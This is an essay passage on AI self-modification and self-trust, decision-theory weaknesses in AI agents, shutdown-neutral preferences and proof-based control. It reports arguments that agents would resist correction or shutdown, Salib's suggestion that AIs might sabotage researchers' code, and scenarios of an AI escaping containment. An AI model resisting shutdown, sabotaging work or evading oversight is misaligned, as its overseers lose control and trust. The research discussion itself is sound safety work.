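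An agent can keep its goals without searching for proofs. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents that maximise expected utility and can rewrite themselves. At every step, the agent does something in the world and also chooses the policy (its rule for acting) or utility function that it will have next. Whether it keeps its goals depends on how it evaluates its plans.

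A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to adopt a function that assigns maximum utility to everything. If each step is worth at most 1, and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, this plan earns the highest possible total, 1/(1−γ). Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it reset its own utility function. After the reset, it has no reason to play well, and its only remaining goal is to keep anyone from changing the function back.

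An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function but predicts that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, no matter what it does now. It sees no difference between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone, so it may wreck itself by accident.

A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts what its rewritten self would do. It leaves the chess bug alone because a successor that is content with any result would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later action will also be optimal by its original utility function, however it breaks ties. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function.

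"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by the original utility function, which Everitt and colleagues assume captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, the theorem is bad news for the designers, because a realistic agent with the wrong goal will resist correction, and one that was meant to learn its goals gradually may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad".

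The theorem also doesn't cover some dangers. The chess agent might tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened, which wouldn't require changing the utility function. The theorem also assumes an agent that acts optimally from the start, so it can't become more capable. Real systems could improve a lot, and a method that let them rewrite themselves without endangering their goals would also let them become stronger.

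### An argument from 2011

Commenters on LessWrong argued about this trade-off before most of the results existed. *AI reflection problem*, a post about a 2011 talk by Yudkowsky, discussed how an AI could prove things about its own proofs and rewrite itself on that basis without losing its ability to do so again. One commenter thought a solution would make general AI easier to build but wouldn't help much with building friendly AI (roughly, AI whose goals are good for people).

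Another commenter doubted the first half of this. Even with a good theory of reflection, the builders would need a far more efficient way of drawing conclusions from evidence than the brute-force methods in the theoretical literature. With one, they might well build a working AI without solving reflection, but its goals would be harder to understand, so it would be less likely to be friendly. On this view, the lack of efficient inference was holding AI back, and the theory of reflection was mostly useful for safety.

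The claim about friendly AI is right about choosing goals. Being able to prove things about itself doesn't make a Gödel machine with a bad utility function any friendlier. But a friendly AI also has to stay friendly, and anyone who had specified good goals would badly need a way to preserve them as the system repeatedly rewrote itself. The method's value for safety therefore depends on people first solving the hard problem of specifying good goals, while it helps a system pursue its goals whether they are good or bad. This seems to be the best reason to worry about this line of research.

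The claim that solving reflection would make general AI easier has held up less well, and the commenter who made it had already given a reason to doubt it. The commenter proposed a machine with a fixed outer program, M, which searches for proofs that a new acting program would do better than the current one, O. Because M never changes, it can find many easy speed-ups without having to trust itself. If a Gödel machine would need a century to find its first rewrite, M could use that century to find a self-modifying version of O. Another commenter asked whether M would then have to consider the effects of O modifying it. That is a fair objection if O acts in the physical world that contains M's hardware. Still, the proposal suggests that a system could get much of the benefit of self-improvement without self-trust.

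Events have mostly supported the reply. Developers made AI far more capable without a theory of reflection, by training neural networks on very large amounts of data. The goals of the resulting systems are hard to understand, as predicted in the reply, but for a different reason. Whatever goals a network has are spread across billions of numbers adjusted in training, and a theorem about self-trust wouldn't make those numbers easier to read. The theory could have brought the benefit hoped for in the reply only if people had built AI in another way.

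### Would self-trust remove a brake?

Some systems might choose not to improve themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI. The successor might have different goals and be better at pursuing them. Salib, a law professor, first posted the argument in 2023 in reply to the common assumption that any capable AI would improve itself as soon as it could.

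His main example is an AI that makes paper clips. It could give its successor a copy of its own reward function, but if that function rewards a system only for the clips it makes itself, the successor will compete with the first AI for metal. Sharing a single reward between the two doesn't solve the problem either, because training can instil a goal that was only correlated with reward. The first AI may have come to value bending wire, because that is how it earned its rewards. The successor may discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting. By the first AI's values, the successor is then a dangerous failure, even though it makes more clips.

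Salib supports this with an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, as if it valued keys at least as much as chests.

Salib thinks that what happens next depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, because most people can follow the argument, and alignment is the hardest, because nobody has managed it. If so, an AI of roughly human ability would recognise the risk before it could align a successor, and would hold off improving itself. Salib predicts that progress would level off at about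 that point, at least if the decision were left to the AI systems. But an AI that had solved alignment could improve itself without this risk, so it would have no reason to stop.

If an AI's inability to trust its own reasoning limits what it can do, a reliable method of self-trust would remove that limit, whatever the AI's goals were.

Salib argues that if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people too would probably solve it soon, and they could then align AI with human interests. That reassurance doesn't extend to self-trust, because people need a way to put the goals they intend into a system, while the system needs only a way to pass on the goals it already has. A method could completely solve the system's problem without helping people put their intended goals into it. People might even give the system such a method by publishing it as safety research.

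The brake may not be strong. People also see the risk in building more capable AI but carry on, partly because their competitors do. Salib, however, thinks AI systems could cooperate better than people, since there may be only a few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. Some improvements also pose little risk to a system's goals. Salib describes faster hardware as a limited and fairly safe kind of self-improvement, although he adds that a large increase in speed might still change what a system cares about.

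Human developers can also keep improving AI whatever the systems prefer. Salib suggests that the systems might then sabotage the work, for example by adding bugs to researchers' code. Few people would want their safety to depend on such sabotage, though he presents it as a way AI might prevent a catastrophe.

Removing this restraint would also take more than logic. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib doubts that an AI could predict when its values were about to drift unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of working out what happens inside a neural network. A system can't prove that its successor shares its goals if it can't identify those goals. For systems like today's, then, self-trust would require both a theory of reflection and a way to interpret networks, and researchers have neither in the form needed.

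### Does any of this apply to neural networks?

Many researchers doubt that work on ideal reasoners matters much, because a neural network has no list of axioms and its developers don't prove a theorem before they train the next one. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sets out the dispute over MIRI's research on self-reference, decision theory and related problems.

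People have made four different arguments for this research. The most modest is that it helps somewhat, for example by revealing ways a flawed decision procedure could fail. A stronger argument is that people are deeply confused about what agents are, and have little hope of making advanced AI safe until they are less confused. MIRI's researchers have compared the situation to planning a trip to the Moon without calculus. The two most ambitious arguments rely on finding an exact theory of rationality. In one, the theory would help people build a single advanced system from the ground up that they understand. In the other, it would help them predict roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network whose workings nobody can follow.

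The critics mostly attack the idea of an exact theory. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, expects that such theories will always be too imprecise to build on. Paul Christiano has suggested that good reasoning may simply be messy. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, observed that this kind of work is close to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which doesn't seem to have been applicable to real systems. He also thought that axiomatic descriptions might take too many resources to use in practice.

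Rice and Manheim record a different complaint, from Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory for many years. He argued that the research might do net harm by advancing capability, and gave this as a reason he had stopped working on decision theory. It is hard to accept both complaints in full, since research that never applies to real systems can't make them more capable. Anyone who accepts both has to believe that the work could help engineers without making anything safe.

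A system could become stronger without becoming safer, because an engineer can benefit from part of an idea, but a guarantee usually fails if any one of its assumptions does. The Gödel machine is a fairly clear example. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version was not feasible until powerful language-model agents appeared, and the systems that followed replaced proof with testing.

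The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents as an attempt to put Schmidhuber's idea into practice. It keeps a growing archive of coding agents. In each round it picks some of them as parents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The machine adds some of the new agents to the archive and discards the rest. Because it keeps many agents instead of only the latest, it can pursue several lines of improvement at once and return to an older one. The agents can't change the procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive. In that respect the design resembles the 2011 proposal for a fixed outer program, M, though it uses tests instead of proofs.

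Some other systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring an agent's whole "clade", a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. This comes closer to Schmidhuber's theorem, in which the value of a rewrite also depends partly on the later rewrites it makes possible.

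Replacing proof with testing makes self-improvement practical, because a system can test a change in minutes even if nobody could ever prove that it was an improvement. But it also removes the guarantee about goals that was part of Schmidhuber's rule. A coding test can show that a new agent writes better code, but not that it would behave as its parent did in situations the test doesn't cover. A change that nobody measures can pass unnoticed into every later generation.

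Neural networks therefore resolve part of the 2011 worry. AI systems don't need self-trust to get better at making AI, and the leading companies already rely on them for this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which draws on the company's internal data, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though code is only a rough measure of progress. It also says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

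METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, published an independent study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of work. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the benchmark performance of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, but that number comes from informal polls and interviews.

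The estimate of overall speed is also rough. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range for the true speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, and says Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still reads the study as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

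People still direct this research and decide which changes to keep, so a method of self-trust would speed up little for now. It would matter more if AI systems began to make those decisions themselves. Each system would then need a reason to believe that its successor shared its goals, and tests of coding ability don't provide one.

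## Do gaps in an AI's decision-making protect people?

A complete decision procedure would close other gaps besides the one in self-trust. An agent's decision rule may work well in ordinary situations but choose badly, by the agent's own standards, when somebody can predict its choice or when it deals with a copy of itself. People might be able to use such a weakness against a dangerous system, in which case repairing it would remove a protection. But anyone else who found the weakness could use it too.

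### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes a version in which a very reliable predictor offers an agent two closed boxes. The agent may take Box A alone or take both. Before the agent chooses, the predictor puts $1,000 in Box B. It also puts $1,000,000 in Box A if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, but leaves Box A empty if it predicts that the agent will take both. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Nozick argued that there are two seemingly valid ways to reason about this choice.

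An agent that follows causal decision theory judges each action by what it would cause. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in Box A. If q is the probability that Box A holds the million, Box A alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. The agent therefore takes both.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges each action by what it should expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that learns it has taken only Box A should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while one that learns it has taken both boxes should expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the certain $1,000, or $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes only Box A, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

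Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 39% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes, the most popular answer.

Nobody can predict a person this well, but someone who has a copy of a program can run it on an offer before making the offer. A program may also face an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 2 and one who cooperates alone loses 1. The causal agent defects, because defecting earns it one point more than cooperating whatever the copy does. The evidential agent cooperates, because the copy will almost certainly do the same. Two causal agents therefore get 0 points each, while two evidential agents get 1 each.

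### Achilles heels

Casper uses the term "Achilles heel" for a weakness in decision-making that meets four conditions:

1. Designers or a training process can put it into a system (implantability).
2. It stays there over time (stability).
3. It makes the system fail in certain rare situations (impairment).
4. It does little or no harm to performance in typical situations (subtlety).

He hypothesizes that even a superintelligent system could have such a weakness, because being very good at reaching goals doesn't guarantee good decisions against an adversary who has found a situation that triggers it. He accepts that this could be false, for example if researchers showed that people could rarely or never build such advanced systems with these flaws.

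His clearest example is a betting game. The predictor again fills two boxes before the agent chooses. It puts −$1 (in effect, a bill for a dollar) in the box it expects the agent to pick, and $3 in the other. The agent can pick Box A, pick Box B or decline to play. If a causal agent thinks the probability that the predictor expected A is q, then the two boxes are worth:

Box A: q × (−1) + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 4q

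Box B: q × 3 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 4q − 1

These values always add up to $2, so at least one box is worth $1 or more. The agent picks that box and expects to gain at least a dollar. But the predictor predicted this choice, so the agent loses a dollar. The agent may remember losing every earlier round and still find the next one attractive, because it treats the contents of the boxes as settled and considers only which box is more likely to hold the $3. After a thousand rounds, it has lost $1,000, although it expected to win at least that much.

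A complete decision procedure with good answers would remove this weakness by declining to play, but an agent can also avoid it without a complete procedure. An evidential agent declines because it would infer from picking a box that the box held the bill. Even a causal agent makes a dollar a round on average if it can toss a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee. A causal agent that had to decide an hour in advance whether to play would also decline, because it would expect the predictor to predict its later pick correctly.

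Evidential decision theory has a different weakness. In the XOR blackmail problem, an honest, omniscient predictor writes to an agent that either the agent will send the predictor $100 or it has a lesion that will harm it later, but not both. An evidential agent pays because paying is evidence that it has no lesion, but paying doesn't change whether it has one. If one agent in ten has a lesion, the rate is the same among agents that always pay and agents that never do. Those that pay lose $100 each time a letter arrives. Casper points out that more sophisticated versions of the theory, which account for the agent's knowledge of its own inclinations, don't help here.

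Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, avoids both losses. An agent that follows it treats its choice as the output of a procedure that may also be running elsewhere, for instance inside the predictor, and chooses the output that would have the best results overall. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem, cooperates with its copy, refuses the blackmailer and stays out of the betting game. Its supporters consider it an improvement on both older theories, though it is often unclear which other processes count as running the same procedure.

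Casper surveys nine possible weaknesses and thinks some could help people contain an AI system, while others could cause failures that nobody wants. The betting game could help with containment or cause such a failure, depending on who makes the predictions. If the invoice agent were a causal reasoner, a thief could use a copy of it to drain the company's account a dollar at a time.

To use the game against a dangerous AI, people would have to predict its choices reliably. This would be easiest while the system was running on their own servers, where they could also switch it off. They would need the weakness most after the system had escaped, but by then it might have altered its code or found a source of randomness. Anyone who held a copy could still predict an escaped system that had done neither, so the weakness might be worth something, but it seems a poor thing to rely on when such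 simple measures defeat it.

### Preferences that leave the off switch alone

Incomplete preferences look more promising as a protection, because people could benefit from them without having to outwit the system. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using them to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown.

Developers could train agents to want what people want, or at least to be averse to resisting shutdown. Thornley thinks they should try both but may fail at both, because each depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting shutdown if it manipulates its user into keeping it running, but not if the user keeps it running because its work is so useful. He therefore looks for a simpler condition that could serve as a further safeguard.

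Two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues from 2015 and a later one by Thornley, show why an ordinary agent is rarely neutral about when it shuts down. It is neutral only when its options are exactly tied, which is rare. Suppose the invoice agent has complete preferences and is indifferent between shutting down tonight with ten invoices paid and tomorrow with fifteen paid. If tomorrow's total rises to sixteen, the agent prefers the later shutdown and has a reason to prevent the earlier one. If tonight's total rises to eleven instead, it prefers to shut down tonight and has a reason to make that happen.

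This argument fails if the agent's preferences are incomplete. The person who can't rank medicine against music still can't rank them after a small pay rise, and an agent could treat early and late shutdown in the same way. Thornley calls the whole course of an agent's existence until it shuts down a "trajectory". He requires the agent to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. By "prefers" he means only that the agent reliably picks one option over another, so an agent that picks between them at random lacks a preference.

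He argues that such an agent, if it also meets some other simple conditions, will maximise expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the chance of shutdown at each time. In effect, it behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't change that chance. Suppose the invoice agent can either leave its off switch alone or spend some time blocking it:

| | Invoices paid if it shuts down tonight | Invoices paid if it shuts down tomorrow | Chance that it shuts down tonight |
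|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Block the switch | 9 | 19 | 1% |

An ordinary agent that wants to pay as many invoices as possible expects to pay 15 if it leaves the switch alone and 18.9 if it blocks it, so it blocks it. Thornley's agent ignores the last column. If it blocks the switch, it pays one fewer invoice whether it shuts down tonight or tomorrow, so it leaves the switch alone. It would do so even if its goal were bad, such as embezzling as much as possible, because the argument doesn't depend on how it ranks outcomes with the same shutdown time.

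An agent that picks at random between different lengths won't necessarily pick at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because real actions rarely guarantee a particular length. In the table, both actions leave some chance of each length, so the agent can compare them, and it prefers to leave the switch alone.

Thornley also has a training method that gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before, so it can do well only by choosing lengths at random. He and his co-authors found that this worked in simple agents trained by trial and error. A language model working for a company is very different from those agents, and even deciding what counts as one of its trajectories may be difficult.

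The protection is also limited. An agent that ignores its effect on shutdown won't use resources to resist it or to preserve the switch. If deleting the switch's software freed some memory and let the agent pay an extra invoice in both columns, it would delete the software. Neutrality about shutdown also doesn't stop an agent from doing damage before anyone tries to shut it down.

### Would an agent complete its preferences?

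Agents with incomplete preferences may be open to their own form of exploitation. Suppose the invoice agent has a one-day run in which it will pay ten invoices, and someone offers to swap this for a two-day run. The agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, so it may accept. The same person then offers to swap the two-day run for a one-day run with nine invoices paid. Again the agent has no preference and may accept. It now has a one-day run with nine invoices paid, and it prefers the one-day run with ten that it gave up.

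Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump. If the agent accepts each offer with probability one half, it loses an invoice a quarter of the time, and someone could repeat the offers. An agent that noticed the danger might decide to rank every pair of options so that nobody could exploit it this way. It would then have complete preferences, so the theorems about shutdown would apply to it again and it would lose the safety that the gap provided.

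Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. For example, it might plan never to accept an option worse than one it has already given up. It could still exchange the one-day run for the two-day run, but it would then refuse the nine invoices. Since it no longer loses anything, the money pump gives it no reason to complete its preferences.

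Some philosophers, including Johan Gustafsson, consider resolute choice irrational because they think preferences between options shouldn't depend on the past. An agent with this plan refuses the nine-invoice run only because of what it used to have. Thornley thinks the objection matters little here, because someone building an agent that allows shutdown needs to know whether the agent can stick to a plan, not whether philosophers would approve. This seems right, but the system's safety then depends on training two dispositions instead of one.

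Thornley's agent could also have a complete decision procedure. It might pick at random whenever it lacked a preference, except where its plan ruled an option out, which would give it an answer in every case. Better decision theory would remove the weakness in the betting game, but it wouldn't automatically remove this protection. To keep the protection, researchers would have to design the procedure around incomplete preferences rather than assume, as much of decision theory does, that a rational agent can rank everything. If the agent could rewrite itself, they would also need it to prefer keeping this design, not just be indifferent to it.

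### The case for solving decision theory first

Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong have held nearly the opposite of the view that gaps protect us. Wei Dai, whose doubts about working on decision theory came up earlier, summarises their position: people have to solve decision theory fully before they build AI at or above human level, because a flaw in the AI's decision-making could be catastrophic even if its goals were good. He lists three ways this might happen.

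The AI might give in to an acausal threat, which can work without any communication between the two parties. The threatener works out from the AI's code, or from a good model of it, that the AI would give in to a certain threat, and commits itself to the threat for that reason. The AI reaches the same conclusion by reasoning about the threatener. If the AI had a sound policy of ignoring such threats, nobody would have a reason to make them.

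The second danger is a commitment race. When two parties bargain, the first to commit irrevocably to a demand can leave the other to choose between giving in and a damaging conflict. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully. If both commit to getting two-thirds of the same resource, they can't both succeed, and each may have to do whatever it said it would do in that case.

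The third danger is that the AI will fail to cooperate with other AI systems when doing so would benefit everyone. Two causal agents that defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma lose a point each. If such agents control large parts of an economy or an army, the loss could fall mostly on the people they work for. But better cooperation between copies of an AI could weaken arrangements in which one AI supervises another.

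Another participant in the discussion with Wei Dai thought these problems were much less urgent than making sure that AI agents don't seize power. The participant found them exotic by comparison, and thought an AI that could modify itself might well repair its decision-making before anyone extorted anything from it. Casper offers some theoretical support for this kind of self-repair, noting that a causal agent expecting to face Newcomb's problem would overwrite its own code so that it would take one box.

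The repair might come too late or not go far enough. A causal agent rewrites itself because of what the rewrite will cause, and a rewrite at noon can't affect a prediction made at eleven. By its old standards, the repaired agent would therefore have good reason to take one box if the prediction was made after noon, but not if it was made before. Similarly, an agent that had already made a rash, irrevocable commitment couldn't undo it by repairing itself. So the reply works best for an AI that has time to think before it meets anyone capable of exploiting it.

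It still seems reasonable to put preventing a takeover first, as the reply does. If an AI's goals are bad, people have no reason to protect it from extortion, unless the extortion would make it do something even worse. The case for solving decision theory first is strongest for a powerful AI with good goals, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI's goals are good.

### What language models know

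Much of this argument assumes that an AI consistently follows one decision theory, but a language model may not. Researchers have begun to test what models know about decision theory problems, which answers they favour and how they act.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tested language models on variations of Newcomb's problem and found that the models tended to take one box. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues used a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases to measure models' understanding as well as their preferences. They found that models that understood decision theory better were more likely to favour taking one box, as were models that scored better on general tests of knowledge and in public comparisons of chatbots.

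The questions have become a benchmark called DTBench. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. The 407 capability questions, such as what a causal agent would do in a described situation, have objectively correct answers. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box, and have no agreed right answer. Random guessing scores about 40% on the capability questions, and a perfect reasoner should score close to 100%.

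The best models have nearly reached that level. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, with Claude Opus 5 answering those that Fable 5 refused. This suggests that a strong model would have little trouble working out what was wrong with the betting game if somebody described it clearly. Recognising the game inside a complicated negotiation is harder, and multiple-choice questions don't test it.

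The same index includes a test in which models judge arguments about subjects such as decision theory, philosophy and AI risk. Cooper and colleagues compare the models' ratings with those of human experts, and the best models still score well below the maximum the researchers think possible. So models have nearly mastered working out what existing theories recommend, but they are less reliable at judging arguments where nobody can look up the answer, and settling which theory is right would require that skill.

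### Which theory they favour

On the attitude questions, more capable models tend to favour evidential over causal decision theory. Across all models with available results, the correlation between capability on DTBench and favouring evidential answers is about 0.8 (where 1 would be a perfect match). It is 0.97 for Anthropic's models alone and 0.55 for OpenAI's. Anthropic also measures this itself, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a section on decision theory among its alignment tests.

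Nobody has established why more capable models tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem. They might have found the better answer, or they might have trained on more text from LessWrong, where taking one box is the popular view. Some people suspect that other companies' models learned the tendency from Claude's output. The answers also depend on the wording of the question. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when simply asked, but took one box when told to disregard what most philosophers think.

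Functional decision theory gives the same answer as evidential decision theory to nearly all the DTBench questions, so the trend doesn't show that models are adopting evidential decision theory in particular. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, reports that this model says no when asked directly whether it endorses evidential decision theory. The commentary suggests that models are moving towards a different pattern, which the benchmark can't measure properly.

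A member of the benchmark's team checked this in the comments. Apart from questions that mixed in other issues, there were 17 on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. Functional decision theory gives the same answer as evidential decision theory on 13 of those, so most of the model's departures from evidential decision theory were also departures from functional decision theory. These look more like remaining inconsistency than a third theory. The team plans to add more questions on which the two theories give different answers.

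If the trend continues, the weakness in the betting game may disappear as models improve, even if no one tries to remove it. That would be a reason not to rely on it for protection, and to worry less that decision theorists are taking that protection away.

### How they act towards similar agents

A model may recommend cooperation in a quiz but defect in a game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers for each setting.

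When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the models were given a score for how similar the other player was, six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but went back to defecting as the score rose further. GPT-4o seemed to choose more or less at random throughout.

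The written reasoning of the models that cooperated suggests they did so mostly out of self-interest. They often treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the payoffs given earlier, and a probability p of a matching choice, cooperating is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better when p is above 50%. A few models assumed instead that the other player would otherwise do the opposite of what they did. This raises the threshold to 75%, because a model that defects might then benefit from the other player's cooperation.

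Kundu and colleagues also prove that agents who reason in roughly this way get close to the best shared outcome when they are similar enough. In a two-player game, each player falls short of that outcome by at most (1 − b) times the range of possible payoffs, where b is the probability that the other player would make the same change of plan. The payoffs above have a range of 3, so at b = 0.95 the maximum shortfall is 0.15 points. The guarantee weakens quickly as more players join, because each player depends on all the others changing together. With eleven players, the chance that all ten others follow is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and the maximum shortfall rises to about 1.2 points. The models also had much more trouble cooperating in a game with more than two players.

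A player could exploit this behaviour by claiming to be a model's near-copy and then defecting. In a later experiment, Kundu and colleagues found that the Gemini and Claude models they tested responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. Models that judged similarity themselves, by reading another model's reasoning, consistently rated the pair as highly similar. The causal agent loses because it ignores a real connection between its choice and another agent's. Correcting this in practice can introduce a different weakness, because the agent could then lose by believing in a connection that isn't there.

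### Training a weakness in

Developers could also give a model a causal tendency by accident. In August 2026, researchers tested this on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They trained it on Prisoner's Dilemmas against another instance of the same model, with the payoffs given earlier.

For each game, the model produced 16 attempts. The researchers scored each attempt by the points it would earn on average against the other 15, and training then reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average and weakened those below it. Suppose k of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator gains 1 point from each of the k − 1 other cooperators and loses 1 to each of the 16 − k defectors, so its average score is (2k − 17)/15. A defector takes 2 points from each of the k cooperators and gets nothing from other defectors, so its average score is 2k/15. Defectors therefore always score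 17/15 more than cooperators, and each round of training makes defection more common, even though all 16 would score 1 if everyone cooperated and all 16 score 0 once everyone defects.

Training changed Kimi's stated views as well as its play in the games. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and only two changed the other way. The model also said that it was irrational to cooperate with a copy of itself in 18 of 20 attempts, up from none of 20 before training.

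The researchers present this as showing that the effect is possible, not as an estimate of its size in commercial training. They chose a very simple setting that would make the effect easy to produce, and they think companies are unlikely to train on games exactly like these. However, companies do train models in settings with several agents, where the pressure might be weaker but there might be much more training. Later training might also override the tendency.

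The experiment supports one of Casper's four conditions by showing that training can implant a preference for causal reasoning, but it gives less support to stability. When the researchers asked the trained model whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this game, it answered no all 20 times, as it had before training. Its written reasoning led back to the view that cooperation is rational. People would find it hard to rely on a weakness that a model can reason its way out of when a question mentions a website, and testers would find it hard to detect such a weakness if it had arisen by accident.

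## Does machine-checked proof make AI safer or more capable?

A developer who can't rely on testing to reveal a hidden weakness might look for a proof that the system doesn't have one. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking each step, that a program or argument meets a written specification. The Löbian obstacle stops a system from trusting in advance every proof that a successor might find, but it doesn't stop anyone from checking a proof that already exists.

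### How a proof checker works

Lean is a widely used language and program for writing and checking proofs. A user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and builds the proof with "tactics", small programs that each move the argument forward a step. The tactics produce a proof term, a data structure that contains the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts the term only if every step follows from the rules. Authors mark any gap they leave for later with the word "sorry", so readers can easily see whether a proof is finished.

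Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that a checker for the proof language Metamath needs only 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. But the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. If each symbol had only two possible values, there would be about a trillion candidates for a proof of 40 symbols. If the problem could be split into two halves of 20 symbols, there would be only about two million candidates to search.

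Because checking is simple, nobody has to trust the author of a proof. Even a highly capable system with harmful goals can't get a false theorem past a correct checker. But the guarantee covers only the theorem as written. Suppose someone proves that the invoice agent sends money only to accounts on the company's approved list. If a thief gets his own account onto the list, the agent can pay him without violating the theorem.

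### Proof as a safety method

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use proof to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. They propose that powerful software should carry a proof that it meets its specification, and that computers, drones and DNA synthesis machines should operate only when given such a proof. AI could write the software and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof, and people would keep control of the specification. They expect that the software would generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of neural networks seem too messy to verify. Instead, AI would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

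"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that only AI built to provably meet human requirements can be guaranteed to stay under control. Part of the argument is that computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile superintelligence may find it. This point has limited practical use because a proof might exist but be too long for anyone to find, so a failed search doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

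Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader version that allows for uncertainty. It has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

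For the invoice agent, the world model would have to cover the bank, the suppliers and people who might send false invoices. The specification might require that the chance of paying a thief more than £1,000 in a year stay below one in a million. The verifier would have to show that the agent meets this requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. At level 9, the verifier gives a limit that the true probability of failure can't exceed, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

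They argue that testing alone can't support this much confidence. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

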